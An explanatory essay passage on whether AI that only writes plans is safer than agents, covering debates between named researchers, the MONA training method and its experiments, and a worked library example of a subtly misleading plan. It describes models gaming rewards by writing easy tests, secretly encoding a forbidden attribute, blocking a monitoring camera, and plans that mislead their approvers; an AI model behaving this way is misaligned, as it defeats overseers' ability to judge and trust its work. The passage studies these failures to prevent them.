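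How much someone loses by refusing to carry out a plan depends on what other people do. If a drug company spends six months studying a plan while a competitor follows a similar one immediately, the careful company may lose the market. Commenters on Karnofsky's argument predicted that people would build agents anyway because agents are faster, as trading programs and autopilots already were. Karnofsky had considered this, and thought that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent in a race for power would probably ignore safety research too, so the answer was to prevent the release.

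Events since then support the commenters' prediction. Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate card, and RentAHuman lets agents hire people directly. Many Claude Code users turned off permission checks that took only a moment to answer. Developers who find approving commands tiresome would probably find typing every command much more tiresome.

Drexler's prediction about strategic decisions may still hold, because a company's board has less to gain from saving an hour on a decision that will shape its next ten years. Plan-only AI therefore seems most realistic for rare, slow and important choices. A government could require it for some of these, such as changes to a power grid, so that careful organisations don't lose out to careless ones.

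### Rewarding plans that work or plans that look good

Even a system that can only write plans learns from how people respond to them. Participants in online forums have described a dilemma for its developers. Rewarding any plan that would work, however unpleasant, may lead the system to produce effective plans that nobody should carry out, while rewarding only plans that look acceptable may teach it to mislead its readers.

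Suppose a developer trains a system to write plans for reducing a hospital's waiting list. If the reward depends only on the length of the list, the system may suggest making it harder for patients to join. If the reward depends on managers' approval, the system may suggest the same thing but describe it as "improved referral quality". Managers who understood what the phrase meant would reject the plan. The system would then learn either to describe the same plan more convincingly or to write a better one, depending on which was easier to find.

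Ngo hoped that training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a very capable system that spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be deadly. He also doubted that a system's thinking would divide neatly into a helpful part and a harmful part. Both were reasoning about systems that did not exist, so neither could cite a direct test.

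Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a partial solution in *MONA* (2025). MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, gives each step credit for the rewards that come after it. If r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step, then:

credit for step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

With MONA, a step gets its own immediate reward plus a(t), an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later:

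credit for step t = r(t) + a(t)

The overseer considers later consequences, but training does not credit the system's actions with rewards that arrive later. Training therefore gives the system no incentive to learn an early step whose only benefit is to make a later trick possible.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code, then wrote the code, and earned a reward if the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, so it collected more reward while the code got worse. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests on their merits and the model gained nothing from making its later job easier. The model trained this way did not learn to write overly easy tests.

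In another experiment, a model had to prepare a loan application for a decision without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then make the decision. The rewards reflected biased past decisions, so knowing the nationality helped the model earn more reward. Ordinary training led the model to secretly encode the nationality in its text, while MONA prevented this.

The researchers also used a simple simulated world in which a program pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The program was supposed to push in one box, after which the camera would end the task. Ordinary training produced a program that blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in more. The program trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

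The results are encouraging because MONA prevented each trick without anyone detecting it. But the tasks were small, and the researchers had built a multi-step trick into each one. A system can still mislead an overseer within a single step, and a whole plan might count as a single step. MONA can also make a system less useful, because the system will not learn a good move if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. An overseer who waited to see the results before approving a step would bring back much of the original problem.

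### A six-step plan for a library

An imaginary town library shows how these arguments apply to an ordinary plan. The library asks an AI system to help it win more money at the council's next budget meeting. The AI writes a six-step plan, and a different person carries out each step. The table compares what each person could notice from their own step with what someone who read the whole plan could notice.

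| Step | Who does it | What they could notice | What a reader of the whole plan could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut the loan period from four weeks to one | Systems assistant | Some people need longer to finish a book | Step 2 removes most of the inconvenience |
| 2. Renew books automatically unless someone has reserved them | Website volunteer | Nothing wrong | Most books will stay out as long as before |
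| 3. Move picture books to the top shelves | Shelving assistant | Small children cannot reach them | The same, if they think about the shelves |
| 4. Report all loans and renewals instead of first loans only | Office clerk | The new total counts more things | Steps 1 and 2 will greatly increase the total |
| 5. Draw a chart comparing the town library with the mobile library | Designer | The gap is very large | The town's figure is inflated |
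| 6. Ask the council to move the mobile library's budget to the town | Library manager | Housebound people would lose their service | The case for doing so depends on the inflated figure |

Suppose the town library has 1,000 books out at a time and each reader keeps a book for four weeks. Under the old rules, it would report 1,000 loans every four weeks. Under the new ones, it would report 4,000 for the same borrowing, because each book counts as one loan and three renewals. If the mobile library lent 400 books in the same period and still reported only first loans, the chart would show the town library lending ten times as many books, when the true figure is two and a half times.

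The shelving assistant would probably catch the mistake with the picture books, because the harm is visible from the step itself. The manager can see that housebound readers would suffer but may decide that the chart justifies it. The clerk has the best chance of noticing the inflated figure, especially after a month, when the reported total has quadrupled but the shelves look as full as before. The others have little reason to object.

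If software carried out all six steps, the picture books would end up on the top shelves and almost everything else would happen the same way. So for most of this plan, Yudkowsky is right that changing who or what carries it out makes little difference. But anyone who read the plan from beginning to end and did the arithmetic could find the problem, whereas the objection assumes that a very powerful plan would be beyond human understanding.

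A rule against carrying out steps that nobody understands would not help, because everyone understands their own step. Even the shorter loan period and automatic renewals serve a good purpose together, because reserved books come back sooner. They become misleading only when the library changes what it counts and compares the result with a figure that someone else counts differently.

The choice of training method could make such a plan less likely. If developers rewarded the AI system whenever a library won more money, it might learn to combine these steps even if nobody intended it to mislead the council. Under MONA, an overseer would instead judge the shorter loan period by the value they expected it to have, and the system would get no reward for any money the change later helped to win. The overseer might still approve the step for the sake of people waiting for reserved books.

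The plan also does not mention that the mobile library counts only first loans. A careful reader at the town library might never find this out, but the mobile library's driver would know. Showing the driver the whole plan before the budget meeting would take a few minutes, and the driver would have good reason to read it closely.
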